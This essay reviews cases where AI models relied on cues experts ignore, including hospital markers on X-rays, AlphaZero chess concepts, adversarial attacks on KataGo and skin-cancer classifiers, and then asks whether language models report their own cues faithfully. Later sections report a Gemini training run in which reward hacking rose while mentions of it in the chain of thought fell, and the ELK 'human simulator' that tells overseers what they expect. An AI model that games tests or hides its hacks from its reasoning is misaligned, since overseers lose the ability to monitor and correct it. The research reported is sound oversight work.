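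## Models that used cues experts do not: cases of error and of discovery

Human guidance helps a model when people's cues are better than the ones it would have found by itself. Researchers have been able to check whose cues were better in a few cases where a model relied on something experts ignore and someone identified what it was. The cue was worthless on chest X-rays, but in chess it was something even grandmasters had missed. Results in several other cases, mostly medical, are still mixed.

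### Hospital marks on chest X-rays

In the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers built thousands of AI systems to recognise the disease on chest X-rays and CT scans. Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee at the University of Washington investigated whether the X-ray models had learned to recognise the disease or something else in the images. According to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, other teams had published instructions for building their models instead of the models themselves. The three researchers therefore built a model typical of dozens of studies and varied it to produce hundreds of versions. These were less accurate on X-rays from new sources.

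That drop didn't prove the models were using a shortcut, since a real sign of lung disease might look different on another hospital's scanner. To find the cue, the team made saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a model's answer. Some maps highlighted the lungs, but others highlighted arrows, printed text or the image's corners. The team then used another network to make negative X-rays look positive and vice versa, and the altered images usually fooled the original models. They also swapped the text markers between a positive and a negative X-ray and found that the models' performance depended on the markers.

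According to the Allen School (2021), the models ignored clinically significant signs and relied instead on dataset-specific features such as text markers and the patient's position.

Suppose hospital A supplies 1,000 X-rays of patients with COVID-19, hospital B supplies 1,000 of patients without it, and each prints its own marker in the corner. A model that uses only the marker will be right every time, even on new X-rays from the same two hospitals. At hospital C, where every X-ray has the same marker, it will give every patient the same answer. If A and B had each supplied 500 X-rays of each kind, the marker would not have predicted the disease, and the model would have had to use something else. DeGrave and Janizek therefore advise every hospital in such a study to contribute both positive and negative cases.

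Patient position is less clearly a shortcut. Hospitals often X-ray people in bed when they are too ill to stand, so position can partly indicate how ill someone is. But the doctor already knows whether her patient can stand, and many people who can't stand don't have COVID-19.

DeGrave and Janizek found that changing a network's design made little difference, while changing the data made a large one. *Training certified detectors to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) supports this finding. It used detectors that each respond to one image property, such as sharpness, and tested whether they could tell positive X-rays from negative ones. In COVIDx, an early public dataset that computer scientists assembled, sharpness and contrast both helped to separate the two groups. Three datasets that medical professionals curated showed no such difference, but they may contain other shortcuts,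 because each detector can find only the property it was built for.

*A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) names shortcut learning as a major reason why a review one year into the pandemic found a lack of clinically viable models. It adds that more data doesn't necessarily help. This is consistent with the example above, where another 1,000 X-rays from each hospital would carry the same markers.

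The problem extends beyond COVID-19. *Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis* (Makino, Jastrzębski and colleagues, 2022) cites a skin-cancer program, approved as a medical device in Europe, that had learned to associate surgical ink on the skin with melanoma. Its false-alarm rate rose by 40% in an outside test. Doctors presumably draw around moles that already worry them, so the ink may well have predicted cancer in the training pictures. If so, the program was partly detecting doctors' suspicion, which can't help diagnose a mole that no doctor has seen.

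### Chess ideas that grandmasters had missed

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games, and plays far better than any person. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) asked whether some of that strength comes from knowledge people lack rather than from faster calculation, and whether people could learn that knowledge.

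They defined a concept as a direction in the network's internal activity, represented by a list of numbers v. Before each move, AlphaZero explores many possible continuations and settles on one. Schut and colleagues compared the continuation it preferred with worse ones it had considered, and looked for the simplest v that satisfied

v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t) for every step t

Here z⁺(t) is the network's activity after t moves of the preferred continuation, and z⁻(t) is its activity after t moves of a worse one. The concept is thus something the preferred continuation has more of at every step. For plans that work by avoiding something, the inequality was reversed.

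This procedure produces many candidates, and a direction that fits one position may mean nothing in others. Schut and colleagues therefore kept a concept only if they could teach it to an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished version in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating it. They trained the earlier version on some of these positions and tested it on others. It improved much more than when they trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidates.

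They then checked for novelty by testing whether they could reconstruct each concept more accurately from the network's activity on AlphaZero's games than on grandmasters' games. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, so fewer than 2% of the original candidates passed both stages.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part in the final test. Each tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. They received no names or descriptions of the concepts.

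| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from solving 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) to solving 24 of 51 (47%). They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two, an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12 for that average, but these gains and losses imply at least 0.32 if each concept counts as one observation. The gain could still be statistically significant, but it is less certain than the published figure suggests.

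The study also had no group of grandmasters who studied random AlphaZero positions, a comparison that had been informative for the AI student. Some of the improvement might come from easier puzzles in the second set, or from players learning to expect strange answers. Schut and colleagues mention both possibilities and call the study a proof of concept. The study counted a puzzle as solved when the player chose AlphaZero's move. That move is probably the better one, given AlphaZero's strength, but the study didn't measure whether the grandmasters went on to win more games.

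In one puzzle, the cue was the position of a Black pawn. The grandmaster moved his bishop to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further up the board, which provoked Black into advancing the pawn, and only then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. This apparently wasted move weakens the defence of Black's king, so AlphaZero can later give up its queen, the most valuable piece, for two lesser pieces and still stand better. If the pawn had not advanced, the same sacrifice would lose. The pawn's position is therefore a valid cue in the sense used here, which one can confirm by moving the pawn and recalculating.

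Grandmasters called some of the ideas "something new" and "not natural". Schut and colleagues struggled to describe what the puzzles for a single concept had in common, and warned that their descriptions may not capture it fully. So the players seem to have learned from examples to use cues that neither they nor their teachers could state properly, much as radiologists learn to sense an abnormal mammogram.

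Most of what AlphaZero learned may be closer to human chess knowledge. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) found that many human chess concepts could be read from its network. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) studied another chess model, which plays at grandmaster level. It identified concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in the model's early layers, but only 50–65% in the deeper layers that produce its best play. Failing to find a human concept in those layers doesn't prove that they contain a better one, because they may store the same concept in a form the test couldn't read.

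### A Go program that beats champions and falls for a trick

Despite the chess result, it would be a mistake to defer to any program that plays better than people do. An example comes from Go, a board game in which players surround territory with stones. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent solely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The opponent won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

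The opponent doesn't play Go well. Its most effective trick is to let KataGo build a ring of stones and slowly surround the ring. KataGo plays as if the stones were safe until it is too late to save them. The same trick worked on other superhuman Go programs without adjustment, and human experts could learn it and beat the programs consistently without a computer's help.

KataGo's developer has tried to fix the problem by training it on positions from such games. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested two of the resulting versions. A retrained attacker beat one of them in 65% of games. After the developer added more positions, another attacker won 56% of games against the newer version, even when KataGo did 65,536 steps of search before each move. Both win rates were below the original 97%, so the extra training reduced the weakness but didn't remove it. The later attacker used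 a bigger, more oblong ring, which suggests that KataGo had learned to recognise the rings it was shown without learning what makes any ring vulnerable.

Whatever KataGo uses to judge whether stones are safe must work in nearly all ordinary games, or it would not beat everyone. But it fails on a shape that rarely comes up unless someone is aiming for it. Human experts judge that position better, and a program that matched them there would be safer, though it would lose most of its games against KataGo if it matched them everywhere. Because KataGo is stronger overall but still fails on this shape, no one can tell from its average results whether to trust it on a particular board.

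### Fine detail in mammograms

Makino and colleagues looked for unfamiliar cues in breast-cancer screening by blurring the images and comparing how this affected radiologists and neural networks. Blurring removes fine detail and leaves the larger shapes. They gave ten radiologists the same 720 exams, with each exam blurred to one of nine levels chosen at random, from none to severe. They then ran the networks on the same exams at every level.

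Blurring made both the radiologists and the networks worse on microcalcifications, tiny specks of calcium that can indicate cancer. Both evidently needed the fine detail, as expected for specks that radiologists often have to zoom in to see. For soft tissue lesions, such as masses, blurring made the networks worse but had almost no effect on the radiologists. This difference between radiologists and networks disappeared when Makino and colleagues pooled the two kinds of lesion, so the overall results alone would have suggested that people and networks respond to blurring in much the same way.

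Next, seven radiologists marked the most suspicious areas in 120 of the exams. For soft tissue lesions, blurring everything outside those areas hurt the networks' performance about as much as blurring the whole image. The networks were apparently using fine detail scattered across the breast, outside the areas the radiologists had marked.

The networks' reliance on fine detail looks much like the COVID-19 models' attention to the corners of an X-ray. But when Makino and colleagues trained new networks on blurred images, the new networks distinguished cancerous soft tissue lesions from other cases about as well as the original ones had. The original networks had therefore relied on fine detail even though larger patterns would have served about as well, at least for this purpose. This reliance makes them fragile, because images also blur when a patient moves during the scan. The detail could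 still be related to cancer. The exams came from a single health system and included only about 30 malignant soft tissue lesions, so we can't tell from them whether the cue would be reliable elsewhere.

Later work offers some evidence that fine detail can be informative. *Early signs of cancer present in the fine detail of mammograms*, from 2023, tested radiologists' first impressions of mammograms taken years before any cancer was visible. Filtering out the coarsest patterns improved the radiologists' performance by 0.65 on the d′ scale, where guessing gives 0. A stronger filter improved it by 0.50, but two other filters didn't produce the same benefit, which is odd if fine detail is what matters. The most helpful filter also left in many patterns that most people wouldn't call fine. The radiologists and Makino and colleagues' networks may therefore have been responding to different patterns.

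If they were responding to the same thing, the description "detail that radiologists do not use" would need correcting. Radiologists in the blurring study had unlimited time to examine each image for the signs they had learned. They might use the texture of the whole breast for a first impression and set that impression aside when they make a diagnosis.

### Skin-cancer programs with sound and unsound cues

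DeGrave and Lee, with Cai and other colleagues, later audited five programs that tell melanomas from harmless lookalikes, as the skin specialist in the earlier example does (*Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*). Two were smartphone apps that anyone could use, and the others came from academic research or imitated a competition winner.

For each program, the team trained an image generator to turn a picture of a mole into two versions, one that the program classified as benign and one that it classified as malignant. Two dermatologists, who didn't know the classifications, chose the version that looked more like melanoma and listed the differences between the two. The differences that recurred across thousands of pairs showed which cues the program was using.

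All five programs relied partly on cues that dermatologists accept. Darker pigmentation was the most common difference for every program, and more colours in a mole usually made a malignant verdict more likely. One app still wrongly flagged a harmless mole for its dark colour and irregular pigment pattern, and the dermatologists on the team said they would have biopsied it for the same reasons.

Other cues came from the skin around the mole, and some may be indirectly valid. Brown spots can reflect years of sun exposure, which raises the risk of melanoma, and hair can indicate where on the body the mole is. Neither appears in established guidelines for diagnosing melanoma, and some programs counted brown spots as evidence of cancer while others counted them as evidence against it.

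The pinkness of the surrounding skin was harder to defend as a cue. DeGrave and colleagues tested its influence by digitally tinting 20,260 images without changing anything else. Pinker images made the program DeepDerm more likely to classify a lesion as benign, and the app Scanoma more likely to classify it as malignant. The same tint can't be evidence for both, so at least one program misused it. Both probably did, since DeGrave says in the Allen School's *More than skin deep* (2024) that pinkness could come from the lighting or the camera's colour balance.

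Darker surrounding skin also shifted verdicts towards malignant, most of all in a program trained only on pictures of light skin. The generated images don't show whether the programs were responding to skin tone or dim lighting. Either would be a problem, because cameras often render dark skin less accurately, and patients with dark skin could receive more false alarms.

Agreement with dermatologists was a poor indicator of a program's quality. Of the five programs, Scanoma's judgments of which of two images looked more malignant matched dermatologists' most closely, but other programs were more accurate. None of the five did well on an outside collection of 282 images that included more varied skin tones and rarer diseases.

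These programs are now old. HealthDay's *Performance of AI, Human Readers Compared for Skin Lesion Diagnosis* describes a 2026 study in which 652 physicians and several AI models diagnosed skin lesions from a set of 1,117 cases. Physicians at every level of experience beat an early type of neural network. According to ReachMD's *Limits of AI for Skin Cancer Diagnosis in Real-World Settings* (2026), a newer model did better than physicians with under three years' experience and as well as those with three to ten, but dermatologists with more than ten years beat every model. The study compared only diagnoses, so the newer model could have reached its higher accuracy while still responding to the lighting.

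### Race in medical images

Radiologists generally believe they can't tell a patient's race from an X-ray. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to do it, using patients' self-reported race. The table shows how well the networks identified Black patients. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Training images | Same source | Two other sources |
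|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, MIMIC collection | 0.98 | 0.96 and 0.98 |
| Chest X-rays, CheXpert collection | 0.98 | 0.96 and 0.97 |
| Chest X-rays, Emory University | 0.99 | 0.97 and 0.97 |
| Chest CT scans | 0.96 | 0.87 and 0.90 |

Unlike the COVID-19 models, the X-ray networks lost almost no accuracy on images from other sources, so they weren't just reading one hospital's markers.

Gichoya and colleagues tried to find out what the networks were using. Predictions from body-mass index scored only 0.55, those from the diseases on a patient's record scored up to 0.61, and those from a combination of age, sex, disease and body build scored 0.65. The signal was spread across the image, since a ninth of the image usually worked nearly as well as all of it. The networks kept their accuracy on images filtered so heavily that the radiologists on the team couldn't tell they were X-rays. However,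 a network trained on data with an equal distribution of diseases scored 0.75, which suggests that disease may matter more than the other tests imply.

The finding also doesn't extend to every kind of scan. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, another 2022 study, used ultrasound videos of the heart. Networks predicted age and sex accurately, including at other institutions, but their predictions of race were weaker and didn't generalize well. The networks seemed to predict race from other characteristics that differed between the racial groups in the data.

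Gichoya and colleagues trained networks to predict race from X-rays, but a model trained to diagnose disease may or may not use the same information. They cite earlier findings that X-ray models wrongly call Black patients healthy more often than white patients, and suggest that the models use race to produce different results. That is plausible, but the gap could have other causes. To show that a model uses race as a cue, researchers would have to change the racial information in an X-ray and see whether the diagnosis changes. They can't do that until they know which part of the image to change.

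The same obstacle makes a ban hard to enforce. A hospital can remove a patient's race from the records it gives to a program, but not from the image, even by blurring it or covering part of it. Gichoya and colleagues therefore recommend measuring a model's performance for each racial group and designing it to perform equally well for all of them, instead of trying to make it blind to race.

If researchers showed that using race made a diagnostic model more accurate, race would be a valid cue of the kind many people forbid. Further accuracy tests would not settle whether the model should use it.

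### Why first impressions did not separate them

An expert who saw only which cue each model used would have had trouble telling the errors from the discoveries. Networks that respond to the corner of an X-ray and networks that respond to healthy-looking breast tissue both seem to use the wrong part of the image. AlphaZero's bishop move looks like a waste of time, and the grandmaster who tried that puzzle missed the idea behind it. A rule against unfamiliar cues would have rejected the hospital markers but also the bishop move, and it would have accepted the dark pigmentation that led to a false alarm.

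High scores didn't separate errors from discoveries either. The marker-reading model in the example is perfect on X-rays from the hospitals it was trained on, and KataGo wins nearly every game it plays against people. More specific evidence helped, mostly from changing the cue and from trying the model somewhere new. Swapping the text markers showed that the COVID-19 models used them, and recalculating without the advanced pawn showed that AlphaZero's plan depended on it. In most of the cases that remain mixed, researchers have only part of this evidence. Makino and colleagues showed that networks used fine detail, but didn't show whether that detail is valid at other hospitals. The signal for race remains predictive at other hospitals, but nobody has shown that diagnostic models use it.

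### How far the published cases are a biased sample

Counting these cases can't show whether unfamiliar cues are usually faults or usually discoveries, because researchers tend to investigate models they already suspect. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee chose the COVID-19 models because some researchers doubted the published results, and Wang and colleagues built an opponent solely to find a weakness. Neither study was designed to estimate how common such faults are.

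A fault is also easier to find if a person can see it, as when a saliency map highlights an arrow. In the skin-cancer audit, dermatologists could record only differences that they noticed and could describe, and DeGrave and colleagues acknowledge that this could hide patterns that only AI uses. Developers of several other skin-cancer programs declined to share their full models, so nobody knows whether the five in the audit were typical.

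Discoveries are harder to confirm than errors, which probably makes them look rarer than they are, especially in medicine. A strong chess program can check a surprising plan in minutes because the rules are fixed, but a surprising sign of future cancer might take years of follow-up to confirm. Until then, it would look the same as a shortcut, and a cautious developer might train the model to ignore it.

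The chess study is selective in the opposite direction. Its 13 concepts came from the small fraction that passed the tests for usefulness and novelty, so they don't show how often a random pattern in AlphaZero is worth learning. Some of the discarded concepts were familiar chess ideas and others applied to only one position, so not all of them were errors. Patterns that are unfamiliar or obscure but neither harmful nor useful may be the most common, and few researchers would write a paper about one.

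## What models say about their own cues

In all of those cases, researchers had to infer a model's cues by blurring images or swapping markers. They can also ask a language model which cues it used, but there is reason to doubt that its answer will be faithful. A language model learns to give reasons mostly from text in which people give theirs, and people often name plausible cues instead of the ones they used.

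### Learning to add and learning to explain

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, adds 36 and 59. They built a stand-in for part of the network from 30 million "features", many of which respond to one recognisable thing, such as a number ending in 6. They then mapped which features influenced which, and checked such maps by suppressing or swapping features in the original model.

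The model used two routes at once. One estimated the sum's rough size by adding something near 36 to something near 60 to get something near 92. The other worked out only the last digit: a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together, these results give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

When the researchers asked the model how it got 95, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. The researchers traced the sum again within this conversation and found the same two routes. The reply was partly right, because the model does look up the last digit of 6 + 9, but the trace showed that it made a rough estimate instead of carrying the 1.

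Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the model learning to add and learning to explain addition separately. Training strengthens whatever internal procedure produces correct sums, and nobody specifies that procedure. Training also teaches the model to write explanations like people's, which for addition usually describe the school method, but nothing in training compares the explanation with the procedure.

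The people who wrote those explanations had probably carried the 1, so a model can misreport its reasoning even if it learned from accurate reports. Experts who misreport their cues add a second source of error. Suppose a hospital trains a program on the decisions and explanations of the skin specialist from the earlier example. The program may learn the weights she uses from her decisions, and the weights she states from her explanations.

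For the man of eighty with the smooth mole, the program would calculate a score of 0.58 and recommend a biopsy. Here is how much each cue would contribute under the two sets of weights:

| | Border | Colour | Age | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights behind the program's decision | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| Weights behind its explanation | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.31 |

Age accounts for most of the decision, but the explanation would lead with the mole's colour, which is fairly even. The specialist would probably find this convincing because she would have given the same explanation.

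The addition example covers one sum in one model. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that their examples show that something can happen, not how often it does.

Their medical examples are more mixed. In one, a woman 30 weeks pregnant had high blood pressure, abdominal pain and a headache. The model suggested asking about visual disturbances, and explained that her symptoms pointed to preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. Features related to preeclampsia were active inside the model before it wrote the word. When the team suppressed them, the model instead suggested asking about loss of appetite, which would point to a different disease. So the reason it gave had helped produce its answer, but it didn't mention that her pregnancy had counted for far more than her other signs.

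In another example, a man had fatigue, mild breathlessness and swollen ankles. The model suggested asking about chest pain and gave an orderly list of reasons, including that the answer would change which diagnosis was more likely. The team couldn't tell from the trace whether the model had compared the diagnoses. A doctor reading these two explanations could not have known that one was better supported than the other.

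### Reasons for calling a portrait fake

Tracing a model's internal steps is laborious, so researchers more often compare its stated cues with its answers. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) did this with 19 vision-language models in *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*. Each model saw four labelled examples and then judged 198 portraits one at a time. A third of the portraits were real photographs, and the rest were AI-generated versions of the same people. For each portrait, the model answered "real" or "AI", rated its confidence and gave a one-sentence reason.

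In an earlier study, 1,667 adults each judged 20 portraits from the same collection. They were volunteers recruited online, so the results may not apply to people who examine images professionally. The table gives accuracy for some of the models and age groups, weighted so that real and AI-generated portraits count equally.

| Judge | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) | 92.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 (July 2026) | 88.6% |
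| Adults in their 20s | 88.5% |
| GPT-5.5 (joint best of the models tested in June 2026) | 87.1% |
| Adults of all ages | 85.2% |
| Adults in their 60s | 65.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (lowest of the 19) | 58.3% |

Kim and colleagues repeated the test with five other sets of labelled examples. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 92.1% and Claude Fable 5 averaged 91.9%, so both beat adults in their twenties.

The models gave reasons much like people's. GPT-5.4 Mini, itself one of the 19 models, sorted 3,738 of the models' reasons into 15 categories. The most common were an overly smooth face (49.4% of reasons) and skin texture (45.4%). After judging all 20 portraits, people ticked the cues they had used on a checklist, most often a painting-like look (68.6%) and texture (65.3%). Eyes appeared in 10.3% of the models' reasons, but 42.8% of people said they had used them. About half of the people also said they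 had relied on feeling or intuition, which the models never mentioned.

To see whether the stated cues were informative, Kim and colleagues compared the accuracy of answers that cited a cue with the average accuracy for the same type of portrait. The table shows the difference in percentage points.

| Cue cited | AI-generated portraits | Real photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Too smooth | +24.4 | −77.6 |
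| Natural or realistic | −73.0 | +17.1 |
| Something about the hair | +2.7 | +1.3 |

Kim and colleagues conclude that the main cues are "verdict markers". Models call a face too smooth when they answer "AI" and natural when they answer "real". This reversal shows that the cues change with the verdict, but it can't show whether the models used them to decide.

Any cue that models mention only when they give one particular verdict must produce such a reversal. Suppose some models correctly label 75% of AI-generated portraits and 80% of real photographs, and mention smoothness only when they answer "AI". Because the answers that mention smoothness all say "AI", they are 100% accurate on AI-generated portraits, 25 points above average, and 0% accurate on real photographs, 80 points below average. These differences are close to the ones Kim and colleagues found, but they would be the same whether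 smoothness was an excellent cue or a useless one, and whether the models relied on it or made it up afterwards.

An honest expert would produce the same pattern. If a dermatologist mentions a ragged border only when she diagnoses melanoma, every diagnosis that mentions it will be right when the lesion is a melanoma and wrong when it is a harmless mole. The reversal may not have appeared for hair because models mentioned hair both when they diagnosed melanoma and when they didn't.

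Kim and colleagues acknowledge that anyone explaining a decision will tend to cite cues that fit it, so they also compared answers that gave the same verdict. Among "AI" verdicts, answers that mentioned smoothness were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those that didn't. Among "real" verdicts, answers that mentioned skin texture were right 25.9 points more often. These stated cues carried some information about the portrait beyond the verdict. For "natural or realistic", the advantage was only 3.5 points, with a margin of error of about 13.

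Even the 12.2 points may overstate how informative smoothness is, because the comparison pools 19 different models. Claude Opus 4.8 answered "AI" for 87% of the portraits, and its "AI" verdicts were right about 74% of the time, compared with about 99% for GPT-5.6 Sol, as calculated from the published accuracies. If the more accurate models mentioned smoothness more often, it would seem informative even if mentioning it had no relation to whether any one model's answers were right. An informative cue may also go unused, since a model might reach its verdict in some other way and then correctly observe that the face is too smooth.

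People's stated cues were not very informative either. Of the nine visual cues on the checklist, only texture was associated with higher accuracy after Kim and colleagues adjusted for age, sex and device. People who ticked it were 3.8 points more accurate. The most popular cue, a painting-like look, had no clear relation to accuracy, and people who said they had used the eyes or abnormal text did slightly worse.

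Kim and colleagues interpret this as a difference between people and models, since at least one human cue had value as evidence while the models' reasons followed their answers. But the two tests aren't equivalent. People described their cues once, after 20 portraits, so their reports couldn't be tied to a single verdict or show a reversal. When a test of the models controlled for the verdict, some of their cues also had value as evidence.

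The study also found that the four labelled examples, which were not part of the portrait, changed the models' answers. When the team reran Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the same examples, 1.5% of its answers changed, compared with an average of 6.8% with different examples. The examples were therefore among its used cues, much as position was for the shoppers choosing stockings. None of the 15 categories covered the examples, so the study can't show whether any model mentioned their influence. The team also told models to judge only what was visible in the image, which would have discouraged them from mentioning the examples.

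### Models that can report their weights

Some models can accurately describe how much weight they give different cues. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini new preferences, then asked the models about them. Co-author Adam Morris also led the study that found people choosing homes had good self-knowledge.

The researchers invented 100 characters, each with one kind of choice to make. Macbeth, for example, was buying a flat, and the flats differed in five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. A computer drew a random weight between −100 and +100 for each attribute, so Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. The researchers trained the models on 50 of each character's choices but never gave them the weights.

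Plunkett and colleagues then had the models make new choices and fitted weights to those choices, as in policy capturing. The fitted weights closely matched the random ones (correlations of 0.84 and 0.87), so the models had learned the preferences. In separate conversations that included none of these choices, the models reported how heavily they weighted each attribute.

Next, the researchers trained the models to report weights accurately, using the true weights of half the characters as examples, and tested them on the other half. The table shows the correlations between the reported and fitted weights.

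| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original models, guessing at the new preferences | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After learning the preferences | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After practice at reporting | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The original models scored near zero, so common sense was no help in guessing these preferences. The trained models therefore can't have been repeating what people usually say about choosing a flat. Haiku, by contrast, seems to have explained its addition by repeating the usual account of how people add. After practice, the trained models' reports were nearly as accurate as those of the people who chose homes in Morris and colleagues' study.

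The practice also improved reports about 100 new characters whose preferences the models had not been trained on. The correlation for these characters rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o mini. This is encouraging, since a hospital would want to know about preferences that nobody had deliberately trained into a model. But the models relied on their own ideas of, say, which cereal Jean Valjean would like, and those ideas probably follow common sense, so a model could have done fairly well by reporting what sounds reasonable.

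Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models introspect. The models may have learned to describe Macbeth's preferences while learning to choose as he would, without inspecting the weights that guide their choices. That distinction may not matter much to someone who wants to know the weights, as long as the reports stay accurate. It would matter if later training changed the models' choices but not their descriptions.

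These results don't contradict the addition example, because the tasks were very different. Plunkett and colleagues named the five attributes and asked only how much each one counted. Haiku had to describe a procedure in its own words, and its training text contained ready-made descriptions of a different procedure. A program that diagnoses moles is in some ways closer to Haiku, since it has to find its cues in an image and was trained on many textbook accounts of how to do so.

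Plunkett and colleagues also tested what models can report when asked, which may be more than they mention unprompted. If so, a model that gives a faulty explanation may still be capable of a better one. They trained the models on examples of correct reports, based on known weights. Developers who reward a model for explanations that merely look right might get a very different result.

### Training the reasoning that people see

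Many recent models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) describes this as a boon for safety research, because people can read how a model seems to have reached its answer. Training a model to write better reasoning by penalising any that looks bad may change only the written reasoning and leave the model's behaviour the same.

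Google saw this happen by accident. The case involved reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way the designers didn't intend, for example by writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem. As Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, explain, a penalty for such behaviour was reaching the model's written reasoning as well as its answers. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026):

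| | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Hacking-related words in the reasoning | Fell by 61% |
| Signs of hacking in the solutions | Rose by 26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

Hacking became more common, but someone who monitored only the model's words would have concluded that it had become much rarer. If the signs in the solutions are a good guide to the number of hacks, there were about 1,260 hacks at the end for every 1,000 at the start. Of these, the number the model didn't mention rose from 112 to about 459.

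In a comparable run where the penalty was no longer based on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused it to stop mentioning them in the other run. The run was small and not part of any product, so the effect may differ in size elsewhere, but Google cites it as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

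A hospital could make the same mistake with a diagnostic program. Suppose reviewers mark down any explanation that mentions which hospital an image came from, because they rightly consider that cue a shortcut. The program can avoid the penalty by ignoring the cue or by leaving it out of the explanation. If the cue improves accuracy on the training data, the second option preserves that gain. The reviewers would then see only explanations about borders and colours, and would lose the evidence that first alerted them to the problem.

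Written reasoning may also become less informative without any such penalty. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a report from the UK AI Security Institute, describes models that increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning. One model solved mathematics problems without visible reasoning that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was problems that would take about six minutes.

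### Two kinds of reporter

Rewarding the explanation that sounds right can also fail for a more general reason. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical model that predicts what security cameras will show, and a planning program that chooses actions whose predicted footage looks good. Some of those actions would tamper with the cameras, making a vault appear to hold a diamond that a thief had already taken. To predict the footage correctly, the model has to represent the tampering internally. The problem is how to train the model to report the tampering to people.

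The obvious approach is to ask the model questions that people can answer for themselves, such as whether the diamond is still in the vault, and reward it for giving the same answers. Christiano and colleagues point out that two very different reporters would do equally well in this training:

- A "direct translator" reports what the model itself represents as true.
- A "human simulator" works out what a person looking at the footage would believe, and reports that.

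The two agree whenever the person is right but disagree when the cameras have fooled her, which is when she most needs the model's help. The training contains only questions she can answer correctly, so nothing in it favours the direct translator.

The problem Christiano and colleagues described for facts about the world also arises when a model reports its own cues. A direct translator would name the cues the model used, while a human simulator would name the cues an expert would expect a competent colleague to use.

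If experts misreport their own cues, the training penalises the direct translator. Suppose the skin specialist grades a program's explanations for 100 moles and accepts an explanation only if she thinks its main reason matters. In 70 cases, the program's decision depended mainly on the mole's border or colour, and in the other 30 on the patient's age, which she thinks hardly matters. The direct translator would earn 70 marks. The human simulator would name the border or colour every time and earn 100, even though 30 of its explanations were false.

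More grading by the same specialist would make this worse, because it would further train the program to predict which explanations she likes. Asking several specialists to grade the explanations might not help either. The GPs in Harries's study agreed more on the weights they stated than on the weights they used, so a panel of experts could reward the same false explanation.

The specialist could avoid penalising honesty by grading explanations against evidence of what the program used. Plunkett and colleagues did something similar, but they trained models on examples of correct reports instead of grading the models' own. They knew which weights they had tried to instil, and because those weights were random, reports based on what people would expect would not have matched the examples. The hospital didn't instil its program's weights, but it could estimate them from the program's judgements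 of thousands of moles and reward explanations that match the estimates. It would then reward the program for naming the eighty-year-old man's age.

A program trained this way might still learn to predict the researchers' estimates instead of reporting its own cues, just as a human simulator predicts people's beliefs. Both approaches would produce the same explanations as long as the estimates were right. But if the program also responded to the lighting in the photographs, and the researchers' model didn't include lighting, the program would get a perfect score for an explanation that left lighting out.

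## Telling a faulty cue from a better one: the tests and what each can show

Neither an expert's account of her own cues nor a program's explanation can show whether the program's unfamiliar cue is a fault or an improvement, so researchers have to test the cue. It makes sense to check first whether the program uses it, then whether it still correlates with the truth outside the training data, and to leave slower work with patients and experts until later.

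### Alter or remove the cue

Researchers test whether a model uses a cue by changing only that cue and seeing whether the answer changes. *Stable but Wrong* (2026) describes a test in which two image classifiers were given 9,000 pictures, each with and without an added marker. The marker changed 33.5% of the answers from a model that had learned to rely on it, but only 1.2% of the answers from a matched model that had not. The small change in the second model shows that the marker did little to spoil the pictures themselves.

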